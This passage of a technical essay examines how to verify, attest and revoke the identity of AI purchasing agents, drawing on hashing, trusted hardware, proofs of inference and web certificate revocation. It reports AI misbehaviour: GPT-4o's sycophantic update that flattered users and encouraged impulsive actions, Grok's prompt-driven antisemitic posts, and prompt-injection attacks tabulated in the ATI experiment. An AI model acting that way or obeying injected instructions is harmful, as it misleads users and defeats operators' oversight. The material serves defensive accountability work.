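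If the travel company had kept its spending rule in a block of text like Paul's persona, the rule could have dropped out of the prompt on the customer's second message. The system identifier, RIPA's stored files and a digest of those files would all have stayed the same. Only a digest of the text that reached the model would have changed, so the result of a strict hash criterion depends on what the operator chooses to hash. RIPA calls for a check on how an agent describes itself after a migration, but this agent had only resumed a session.

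### Changes behind a public name

GPT-4o also changed sharply while keeping its name. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

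In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" referred in turn to the old version, the new version, the new version with a different prompt, and the old version again. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not proactively announced it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. For most of them, the only sign that the model had changed was the way it talked to them.

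Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, went wrong twice in 2025 because of changes to its instructions. On May 14 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change that had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on.

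An unauthorised edit breaks RIPA's chain of approved versions, so by that criterion the Grok of May 14 was not a proper continuation of the Grok of May 13. That finding could be useful inside xAI, but it would be a poor excuse to the public, because xAI ran the chatbot on both days and was responsible for controlling who could edit the prompt.

The second failure began on the night of July 7, when an update to the software around Grok brought back some old instructions. Over the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said it experimented with removing parts of the instructions and identified three lines as responsible, one of which told Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI also said the root cause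 was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. A system identifier tied to the model would have been the same before, during and after the episode.

xAI's experiments are the sort of comparison that the explanation argument requires, and the company could make them because it controlled both the model and the instructions. Outsiders were worse placed, even with the published prompts. Over the July 4 weekend xAI had added a line to its public instructions about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. Yet one of the lines that xAI later blamed, about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, was missing from the published history. The software developer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal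 its system prompt*, noticed the gap and recommended that xAI update the public record automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

### When the digest and the behaviour disagree

The strict hash criterion would have caught the GPT-4o update and both of Grok's changes, provided the digest covered the instructions in use. But it is an unreliable guide to behaviour. Let $c$ be an agent's configuration, $x$ everything it reads during a task, and $\pi(a \mid c, x)$ the probability that it takes action $a$. The digest $H(c)$ depends only on $c$. If the record is complete, two agents with the same digest have the same probabilities for the same $x$, but they may act quite differently on different inputs. Two agents with different digests may also act alike.

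Correcting a comma in the prompt changes the digest but rarely affects what the agent books. Larger changes can also have little effect. The paragraph that Kang and colleagues added about the new backend made no significant difference to any model's compliance, and replacing GLM with DeepSeek changed every weight but made no measurable difference. In both cases, their intervals include effects of a few points. Still, an airline that refused every agent whose digest had changed would turn away many that behave as they did before.

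Ignoring small edits isn't safe either. A three-line edit was enough to transform Grok. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a milder case. After one label was changed in the text that an agent reads at startup, the number of self-descriptions that included the agent's full name rose from one of eight to seven of eight. The exact figures are uncertain because the study took only one answer for each of eight profiles, but nobody could have predicted the effect from the length of the edit.

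Text from outside can change an agent's behaviour while its digest stays the same. xAI found that Grok 4 could give a disturbing answer when users asked for its surname. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Before July 8, a model with the same weights and prompt would have found no such meme. The digest would have changed only when xAI fixed the problem by editing the prompt. Prompt injection on a hotel's web page would likewise leave the travel agent's digest unchanged.

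Behavioural tests can detect some of what a digest misses, but they also have gaps. Before the April update, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update. A relying party that defined "the same agent" as one that passes the same tests would have accepted the update too.

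The travel company could use more than one criterion. It could keep K as the permanent name that customers use in complaints, give each combination of model and prompt a version number, and record a digest with every order as evidence for later disputes. A new digest would be a reason to repeat the tests, but it would not prove that the agent had become unreliable.

Memory makes this harder. An agent that saves notes from its conversations alters its own configuration as it works. If the digest covers those notes, the airline will see a new agent after almost every booking and will soon ignore the changes. If the digest leaves them out, a malicious instruction that the agent saved on Wednesday can affect every order it places on Friday, and the digest will still match Monday's.

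## Tying an identity to weights and prompts

A configuration digest reduces everything that shapes the purchasing agent to one short string. The travel company could compute one in minutes, but it would have much more difficulty convincing the airline that the digest describes the agent that placed Friday's order, because the company would normally compute the digest itself.

### Building the digest

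Suppose for now that M1 and M2 have open weights and that the travel company runs them on its own machines. With $H$ as the hash function, the company could build the digest as follows:

1. Weights: a large model comes as dozens of files. The company hashes each one, then hashes the list of results to get $h_W$.
2. Fine-tune: this is often a small separate file that adjusts the main weights. Its hash is $h_F$. If there is no fine-tune, the company hashes the word "none".
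3. Prompt: the company picks a random number $r$ and computes $h_P = H(r, P)$, where $P$ is the full text of the prompt.
4. Tools: the company lists each tool's name, address and description, adds a hash of the code where it has the code, and hashes the list to get $h_T$.
5. Everything together: $D = H(h_W, h_F, h_P, h_T)$.

The company should state the length of every item within each part. Otherwise, two different tool lists could form the same text when joined and produce the same hash. The company can also add hashes for the harness and the sampling settings in the same way.

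Here is what Thursday's swap does to the digest, with invented values cut to four characters:

| Part | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, $h_W$ | 3f9a | c27e |
| Fine-tune, $h_F$ (none) | 81d0 | 81d0 |
| Prompt, $h_P$ | 5b11 | e904 |
| Tools, $h_T$ | a6c3 | a6c3 |
| Digest, $D$ | 70de | 1f48 |

If the airline receives only $D$, it learns only that something changed between Monday and Friday. If it also receives the four separate hashes, it learns that the weights and the prompt changed and the listed tools did not, without seeing any of them. The company could later show a court the prompt alone, and the court could check it against $h_P$. The tools row is the least reliable, because another firm runs the fare search and could change the search without telling anyone.

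The random number $r$, called a salt, keeps the prompt private. Nobody can guess a file of several hundred gigabytes, but a prompt may be a few ordinary sentences. A competitor who suspected that P1 contained a rule about spending limits could hash a million versions of it in about a second and look for a match. With a secret 256-bit salt in the hash, the competitor would also have to guess the salt, which is infeasible. The company stores the salt with the prompt and gives both to an auditor who needs to check them. It should keep the same salt until the prompt changes, because a new salt would change the digest even if the prompt were the same.

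A signed digest can also be out of date. On Friday the company could send the airline a report that it had signed on Monday, with M1's hash in it, and the signature would verify. To rule this out, the airline sends a fresh random number $n$, called a challenge, and accepts only a report of the form

$$\mathrm{Sign}(D, n, H(o))$$

where $o$ is the order. Monday's report cannot contain a number that the airline chose on Friday, and the hash of the order prevents the company from attaching the report to a different purchase.

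But if the company signs this report with K, the airline still has to trust the company about $D$. A dishonest company could run M2 but hash the files of M1.

### The Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a system that lets one organisation check whether another's agent is running its approved configuration. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which writes the agent's approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Every request carries a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. Nguyen and Husain examined several open-source agent governance tools in October 2026 and found none that let another organisation make this check.

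To measure how well the checks work, they simulated a group of eight organisations and ran attacks on two of them, adding one layer of defence at a time. They ran each attack 75 times, using five wordings on five models with three runs each, though errors reduced the number in a few cases. Five judge models voted on whether the defences had stopped the attack. The table gives the share of attacks stopped just before and just after they added attestation.

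| Attack | Before attestation | After attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Someone adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A document that the agent reads contains hidden instructions | 52% | 52% |

The figures before attestation depend on whether the models refused to cooperate. The replacement model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work it received, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap. Two models never resisted prompt injection, shown in the last row, while another resisted it 93 per cent of the time. Attestation made no difference to these results because the agent was running exactly the model, tools and prompt its operator had approved.

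The 100 per cent results are weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests. A program that compares two stored values gives the same answer every time, so running it 75 times adds little to running it once. The whole simulation also ran in a single process, where the program compared the agent's current settings with values it had recorded at set-up. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, have never had public weights, so the program can only have compared their names. It also identified tools by name, so it might have missed a change to the code inside a tool that kept its name.

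The experiment also differs from the airline's problem because, in the simulation, the organisation that received a request checked its own agent before that agent answered. Nguyen and Husain released a software package in which the caller reports on itself, but their results come from the simulation, and they did not test the package in the same way. The caller's host computer writes the report, and they acknowledge that a compromised host could falsify it.

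The results therefore do not cover a dishonest operator, or an honest one that later decides to change the configuration, because the travel company's own authority decides which configuration counts as approved. After Thursday's swap, that authority could issue a token listing M2 and the edited prompt, and every check would pass. ATI is better suited to catching changes that the operator did not approve, like the unauthorised edit that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in May 2025. All the checks on a request take only about 174 microseconds.

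### Hardware that reports what it loaded

To convince a sceptical airline, the measurement has to come from something the travel company doesn't control. One candidate is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs software in encrypted memory, where even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter it. The processor can also sign a report of the software it has loaded, which makes remote attestation possible. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this now extends from the main processor to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models. For the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

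1. When the protected machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. It signs the result with a key that a chain of certificates links to the chip's manufacturer.
2. The GPU produces a signed report of its own, and releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the whole chain has passed inspection.
3. The loaded software hashes the weights, the prompt and the tool list, and adds the digest and the airline's challenge to the report.
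4. The airline verifies the signatures and compares the hashes with values that it already accepts.

The hardware measures only what it loads at the start, so the company has to write software that carries out step 3. The airline then has to know that this software measures the prompt correctly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) says this requires open-source software and some way to distribute or verify the hashes of models. So someone has to read the code and publish the hash of the version they read.

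The company could also have the protected software create the signing key and never release it. A valid signature would then show that this particular software had signed the order. If the software signed only when the digest matched a fixed value, the company could not swap the model and keep using the key. This comes closest to what people may already assume an agent's signature means.

The protection adds little overhead. When Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one H100 GPU, protection reduced its output by about 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15 per cent with only one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7 per cent for a model of that size and close to zero for one with 70 billion parameters. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services of this kind, mainly to keep users' data private.

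In exchange, the airline has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences. Protected environments can leak information through side effects such as timing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that manufacturers have accepted weaker protection against physical tampering to keep the overhead low. That weakness matters more for accountability than for privacy. A customer who worries about a cloud company's software may not expect its staff to open up the servers, but a travel company that wanted to fake its reports might have the machine in its own office. The airline would have better evidence if the machine were in a data centre run by a firm with no stake in the order.

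### BAID and proofs about the program

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use such proofs to make an agent's program part of its identity. In their system, BAID, the agent's identifier contains a hash of its program and a hash of its security settings, and a public blockchain stores the identifier. When the agent acts, it produces a proof that

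$$P(x_{\text{pub}}, x_{\text{prv}}) = y \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Commit}(P) = C_P$$

The proof shows that some program $P$ turned the public and private inputs into the output $y$, and that $C_P$ is the value registered for $P$. A thief who had the agent's key but ran different code could sign messages but could not produce this proof.

A BAID session begins with a proof that the owner's face matches a stored template, followed by one that the agent's settings match the registered hash. Each turn of the conversation then gets its own proof, which includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can leave out a step or change the order. On an Apple M1 computer, each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to generate. A three-turn session took about 160 seconds, and checking the final proof took 93 milliseconds. The proofs grew from 238 kilobytes to 1.2 megabytes during the session, although their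 size should stay constant according to the paper's appendix.

The program in these proofs is the harness. The model usually runs on a supplier's server, and its reply enters the calculation as an input. If the company's program or settings name the model, Thursday's move from M1 to M2 would change the identifier, but the supplier could still replace the weights behind that name and leave the identifier the same. The owner can also register a new program at any time, but this leaves a dated record on the blockchain, so the airline could at least see that the program had changed.

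Lin and colleagues want to use records of the encrypted connection to prove which server sent the reply. As they describe it, however, a dishonest operator could invent a reply, encrypt it with the connection's keys and produce a proof that it came from the supplier. This is possible because both ends of the connection share the keys that authenticate the data, and in BAID the agent's side supplies those keys to the proof. Other designs prevent this by giving part of the key to a third party.

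BAID is more convincing for the parts of an agent that don't involve the model. If the harness contains a line of code that blocks any fare above the customer's limit, a proof can show that this line ran before the agent placed the order. The airline would still have to trust that the harness received the right price and limit.

### Proofs of inference

The model's calculation, called inference, is much harder to prove because a single answer can take trillions of operations. Proofs are possible because checking a result can take much less work than calculating it. If a server returns $C$ as the product of two large matrices $A$ and $B$, the person checking can pick a random vector $v$ and test whether $A(Bv) = Cv$. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices, and a wrong $C$ will almost certainly fail. Modern proof systems use more elaborate tests at random points, and the person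 checking doesn't need the weights, only a short commitment to them that works much like $h_W$.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a committed model produced a whole reply from a given prompt, including each random choice of word and the decision to stop. Ordinary inference isn't exact enough for this, because rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests running at once. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. The person checking also supplies a random value that determines the word choices, so whoever runs the server can't keep generating replies until they get one they like.

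The computing resources needed for such proofs have fallen quickly, at least on GPUs. The figures for zkLLM, an earlier system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for Anthropic's FlashProve come from Solberg.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB |
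| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |

Proofs are still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens (words or parts of words) from the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes only milliseconds because it reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving the entire calculation. This method checks less, so it is more likely to miss a small change to the model.

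Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is reasonable for a 1,150-euro ticket, though 92 seconds is a long wait for a booking. Because the calculation is exact, the company could perhaps store the inputs and produce the proof only if somebody disputed the order.

To check a Sable proof, the airline also needs the complete text that the model received, including the system prompt, which the travel company may not want to share. The proof applies to the whole-number version of the model, so the company would have to run that exact version for its customers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next word as the usual version only 86 per cent of the time, but on two newer models, scores on standard tests stayed within two points of the usual version, so the difference is less serious than it sounds. Every proof also reveals a little about the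 weights, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model. This rules out Sable for suppliers that keep their weights secret.

FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token. That isn't enough for a purchase order, where the price alone may take several. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard, and a truncated reply still passes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is designed for suppliers' commercial services. It fixes the hidden weights when the supplier publishes its commitment, before anyone asks for a proof, and keeps them hidden however many proofs the supplier issues.

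### Signed files and weights made from a key

A much simpler measure is for the model supplier to sign its files. Otsuka and colleagues describe two existing tools, Sigstore and SLSA, that people have extended from ordinary software to AI models. They can provide signed records of how a developer trained, fine-tuned and prepared a model for use. If the travel company downloads M2, it can check that its copy matches the file the supplier released. The airline can also use the supplier's signature to find out which model has the hash c27e. But the signature doesn't show which model the company is actually running. Signed files are still useful because they give the other methods a trustworthy value to compare against.

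At the opposite extreme, Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, makes it impossible to change an agent's weights without changing its key. Suzuki's agent calculates its weights from its private key, using a standard function that expands a short secret into a long series of random-looking numbers:

$$W = \mathrm{HKDF}(sk, \text{tag})$$

Here $sk$ is the private key and the tag is a fixed label. A blockchain stores a hash of $W$ when the agent first starts. Each time the agent acts, it must prove that it used weights matching that hash. During a 2.36-day run on a test network, the agent stopped and resumed twice, and the network rejected none of its actions. When Suzuki substituted other weights, the network refused them.

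The agent's neural network has 416 random weights that never change, whereas a language model has billions and gets its abilities from training. A 256-bit key can produce at most $2^{256}$ different sets of weights, a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so there is practically no chance of finding a key that produces a trained model. The method also doesn't cover prompts or tools. Even for this small agent, Suzuki still has to rely on whoever holds the key, who can halt the agent or take it over. An operator of a normal agent could imitate the idea by creating a new key for each configuration, but others would have to trust the operator to do so, because no mathematical constraint would enforce it.

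### When the supplier runs the model

If the travel company rents M2 through an API, it has no access to the weights and can't compute $h_W$. It can still hash its prompt, tools and harness, and protected hardware could attest to all three. But it knows the model only by the supplier's name for it, so the airline would have good evidence of the prompt, tools and harness and only a secondhand claim about which model is running.

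The supplier would have to fill the gap, and it has the same options as before. It could sign a receipt for each reply, containing hashes of the request, the reply and the weights. In Lampson and colleagues' terms, this gives the airline "the supplier says M2 produced this reply", which may be false but is a definite statement that a court could examine. The supplier could instead run M2 on protected hardware and pass the reports on to its customers. Customers can neither turn on this protection nor verify it unless the supplier allows it, which *From Models to Services* (2026) calls a decisive limitation. The third option is for the supplier to provide proofs of inference that keep the weights hidden.

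In each case the airline needs to connect the supplier's evidence with the travel company's. Both should contain the hash of the same request, because otherwise the company could send the supplier one prompt and show the airline another. If the supplier adds its own instructions to the request, the evidence has to cover those too.

The airline could compare hashes of the secret weights to check that they had not changed between Monday and Friday, although it could not learn from a hash what the model is like. If an outside laboratory had tested the model and recorded the same hash, the airline would also know that the results applied to the weights now in use.

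### Audits from outside

Without the supplier's help, the travel company can only study the answers it receives. It has a reason to do so, because a supplier can save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model, such as a smaller one or a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits.

Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect this, with discouraging results. Earlier classifiers had identified which of several models wrote a text with about 98 per cent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used the same approach to distinguish models from their compressed copies, accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Benchmark scores were also nearly the same. For example, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.8. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family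 and developer, and a line in the system prompt could make the answer false.

A statistical test can compare a provider's answers with a set from the genuine model. In experiments, it sometimes detected a large compressed model when the provider used it for every request. When the provider used the compressed model for only a fifth of requests, the test flagged it about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model.

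The best evidence came from the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which are very sensitive to the weights. But these probabilities also vary slightly with hardware and software, and many providers restrict access to them. As of March 2025, OpenAI provided them for only the 20 most likely words at each step, and Anthropic did not provide them.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, get better results from text alone. Their auditor needs its own copy of the model that the provider claims to run, and uses it to measure how surprising each answer is. Let $s_t$ be the surprise at token $t$, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. Let $\bar{s}_t$ be the surprise one would expect on average if that model were writing, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The score of an answer is

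$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s}_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

If the claimed model generated the answer, $z$ should usually be close to zero. A different model will sometimes produce words that are very unlikely under the claimed model, which makes $z$ large.

Even honest providers use different sampling settings, usually without saying so, and these shift the scores of all their answers. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature, the main setting for randomness, that brings the average score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than a set number, between 5 and 8 out of 200 in the main tests. Mei and colleagues chose these limits by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 sets of legitimate settings.

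In tests on 26 services that offered one of two open models in an ordinary way, the method wrongly flagged each service in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. A further test mixed in real answers from other models. The table shows how often the audit detected a provider that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10 per cent of 200 requests.

| Model actually used | Short answers | Long answers |
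|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from a third-party provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own service | 42% | 0% |

Each audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. For the previous release from the third-party provider, doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the detection rate to 62 per cent on short answers and 93 per cent on long ones. For long answers from the developer's own service, more requests barely helped, and the audit caught at most 7 per cent of cases, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

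That failure is a problem because suppliers update a model by moving to a neighbouring release. The audit also missed heavily compressed copies when their answers were short. It flagged one provider in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones, even though that provider was running the right model and openly adds its own system prompt. A customer might still want to know about the extra instructions.

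The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so the travel company could not use this method on a supplier that keeps them secret. The airline couldn't use it even with the weights, because it receives only orders and not the text the model writes. Even a successful audit applies to a batch of answers, not to each one. If a supplier used the wrong model for one request in ten, the auditor could detect the cheating without learning which model had handled Friday's booking.

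### What an exact match is worth

Suppose the travel company had done everything right, and on Friday the airline had received a fresh report from protected hardware with a digest that matched M2 and the edited prompt. The customer would still have paid 1,150 euros. A matching digest shows which configuration ran, but not that it is safe. People could easily read "attested" as "tested", just as they misread the padlock.

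Evidence about safety always comes from testing a particular configuration, and people can use a match to check whether that evidence applies to the agent they are dealing with. If an auditor puts M2 and the edited prompt through 1,000 varied bookings and the agent never exceeds a limit, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident, by a common statistical rule, that the agent would overspend on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 bookings of the same kind. The airline can rely on that figure only if it knows that the same configuration placed the order.

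If the auditor had instead found 40 overspends, the airline could refuse orders that carried that digest, and an issuer might withdraw the agent's credential. Investigators looking into Friday's purchase would also know which weights and prompt to load to test whether M1 would have bought the same ticket. The auditor's figure would cover hotel pages with hidden instructions only if some of the 1,000 bookings had included them.

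## Revoking an agent's identity

If an auditor found that M2 with the edited prompt overspends, an issuer would have to revoke the travel company's credential, and every airline would have to learn of the revocation. Both steps have often failed on the web.

### Four things to revoke

*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) gives three examples of events that should lead an issuer to revoke a certificate: the holder changes its name, the holder's relationship with the issuer ends (as when an employee leaves the company), or someone may have stolen the private key. Thursday's swap was none of these. An agent also has parts besides its name and key, and a fault in one part doesn't always require withdrawing the others.

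| Object | Reason to revoke it | Who may know first | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Someone has copied the private half of K | The travel company, if it notices | The company's business, with a new key |
| Binding | The issuer certified an impostor | The issuer or the real company | K still works, but nobody should link it to the company |
| Authority to act | The customer no longer wants the agent to book | The customer | The agent's work for other customers |
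| Configuration | M2 with the edited prompt overspends | An auditor, the company or the supplier | Orders signed with K, once the company restores M1 and P1 |

Revoking a configuration can be temporary, because M1 with the old prompt is as good on Saturday as it was on Monday, whereas a stolen key never becomes safe again. An issuer for agents would therefore probably want to be able to suspend a certificate. Web certificates offer no precedent, because the rules of the CA/Browser Forum (2026), an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, do not allow suspension.

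Airlines could share a list of digests to refuse, but the company could add a comma to its prompt and get a digest that wasn't on the list. A list of approved digests is safer. Revoking a configuration would mean removing its digest from that list, though someone would have to approve every harmless edit.

### When a swap should count

The Forum's rules nearly cover a model swap. An issuer must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it has evidence that someone stole the key. It has up to five days to do so after learning of "a material change in the information contained in the Certificate". If the travel company's credential named M1, the move to M2 would presumably be a material change. The edited prompt would count only if the credential covered the prompt.

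In *Reasons to Revoke*, Ponds-White (2024) asked what the rule about material changes adds, since certificates describe a point in time. The same question applies to agents. If an issuer certifies that the agent was running M1 when the issuer checked, that remains true even if the model later changes. If it certifies that the agent will run M1 until the credential expires, it has to keep monitoring the agent or rely on someone to report a change. An issuer that names a model should therefore state which claim it is making.

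It would also need to choose a trigger. There are at least three candidates:

- Any change in the configuration digest. Software can detect this automatically, but corrected spelling mistakes and saved notes would trigger it too.
- A failed test. This targets the behaviour that relying parties care about, but someone has to repeat the tests after each change.
- An undeclared change. The operator can change the agent as long as it reports the new configuration, and loses the credential if it is caught running something else.

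The third option seems the most practical, because it penalises concealment and lets each airline decide whether to accept M2. It still depends on somebody finding out about the change. The travel company knows about its own edits but might lose business by reporting them. A supplier that updates a model would probably never see the credentials that name the model.

Under the Forum's rules, anyone can report a problem with a certificate, and the issuer must investigate and send preliminary findings within 24 hours. Someone who finds a leaked private key can prove it by signing a message with it, but an airline that suspects a swap may have only a few odd bookings as evidence unless it receives attestation reports.

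Ponds-White also pointed out that issuers have an incentive to write few rules. Issuers write some of the rules in their customer agreements, and they must revoke within five days of learning of a serious breach, so having fewer rules makes it easier to comply. An issuer that made operators declare every prompt edit would create work for itself, and a competitor could sell credentials without that condition.

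### Lists and online checks

The older way to announce revocations is a certificate revocation list, or CRL. Each issuer regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked, and relying parties download it. If the issuer publishes weekly, a relying party may not learn of a revocation for a week. The lists can also be large. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes, but some lists reached 76 megabytes.

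With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser instead asks the issuer about one certificate at a time. The answer is small and can be more current, but sometimes none arrives. Most browser makers chose to let the connection proceed in that case, which is called soft-fail, because otherwise a fault at an issuer could make thousands of websites unreachable. However, an attacker who can intercept a connection can often block the status check too, as Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explained, which makes the check useless when the user needs it.

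Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browsers and operating systems. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it couldn't obtain the certificate's status. Chrome used a list from Google that contained 0.35 per cent of all revocations. More than 8 per cent of the certificates in the study had been revoked, including those revoked after a serious security flaw in 2014. Liu and colleagues described a deadlock in which website administrators rarely revoked certificates and browsers rarely checked for revocation, so each side's inaction gave the other little reason to act.

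Online checks have since declined for another reason. Let's Encrypt ended its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, after handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gave privacy as the main reason, because each request showed the issuer which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025) announced that Google's issuer would keep its service until May 1, 2026, for customers who needed more time. A status service for agents would have a similar privacy problem, because its operator would learn which airlines deal with which travel companies, and how often.

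Firefox now avoids both problems with CRLite. The browser downloads a compressed record of every revoked certificate in the public certificate logs, updates it every 12 hours and checks certificates against it on the user's device. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, the downloads total about 300 kilobytes a day, whereas the full lists are 300 megabytes. Chrome's list still covered only about 1 per cent of revocations, or 35,000 out of 4 million. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reported that CRLite reached Android phones with Firefox 145, so the finding that no mobile browser checks for revocation is out of date.

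An airline could use a similar list for agents, if issuers agreed on a common log to build it from. The airline would also need to know why an issuer had revoked each credential, because it should refuse everything signed with a stolen key but might accept orders from a company that had gone back to M1. On the web, issuers give no reason for about half of revocations.

### The response to Heartbleed

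On April 7, 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that let attackers read parts of a server's memory without leaving a trace. The stolen data could include the server's private key. Administrators had to repair the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues identified 107,712 vulnerable certificates on the million most popular domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, administrators had not replaced 73 per cent of them and had not revoked 87 per cent. When administrators did replace a certificate because of Heartbleed, they failed to revoke the old one in 60 per cent of cases. In 4.1 per cent, the new certificate used the same key as the old one, so replacing it did not help.

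Revocations fell sharply at weekends, which suggests that the delay came from waiting for people to act. The issuers' equipment was not the main cause, since 95 per cent of issuers had published a fresh revocation list within the previous day. Some of the vulnerable certificates that nobody had revoked were not due to expire until 2020.

Heartbleed was in the news in 2014, the remedy was clear, and the administrators' own sites were at risk. An operator has much less reason to revoke an agent's credential after a model or prompt swap, because nobody has stolen anything from the operator and revocation would interrupt its own sales. An accountability scheme that relies on operators to revoke after a swap would probably see a lower revocation rate than the web did after Heartbleed.

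Issuers can hesitate to revoke credentials too. In 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered a bug in one of its checks and announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates. It revoked 1.7 million, according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021), and left many of the others in place to avoid disrupting working websites. If M2 proved faulty, an issuer with thousands of customers running M2 would face similar pressure not to revoke their credentials.

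### PGP's owners and the 2019 attack

PGP has no central issuer that can revoke a key on its owner's behalf. The owner normally signs a revocation statement with the key and uploads it to a key server, and everyone who uses the key has to download it. An owner who has lost the private key can't sign a statement, so careful users prepare one in advance or authorise somebody else to revoke the key for them. People who signed the key to vouch for who owns it can withdraw their signatures, but that doesn't revoke the key.

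In June 2019, attackers added huge numbers of junk signatures to the public keys of Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, two contributors to the PGP community. The main network of key servers let anyone add a signature to anyone's key, and its designers had made deletion practically impossible to prevent censorship. GnuPG could become extremely slow or stop working when users downloaded one of the flooded keys.

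Hansen advised people at high risk to stop using the network immediately. But they also relied on it to learn which keys had been revoked, so if they stopped, they might keep trusting a stolen key. GnuPG's developers soon made the program ignore other people's signatures on keys from the servers by default. This protected users from the attack, but the web of trust depends on those signatures.

A public register of agent revocations would face the same conflict. If only operators can write to it, they can choose not to report a bad configuration, but if anyone can, a competitor could file many false reports about the travel company. The register would need someone to check reports before publishing them, which is much of what an issuer does in a PKI.

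### Shorter certificates

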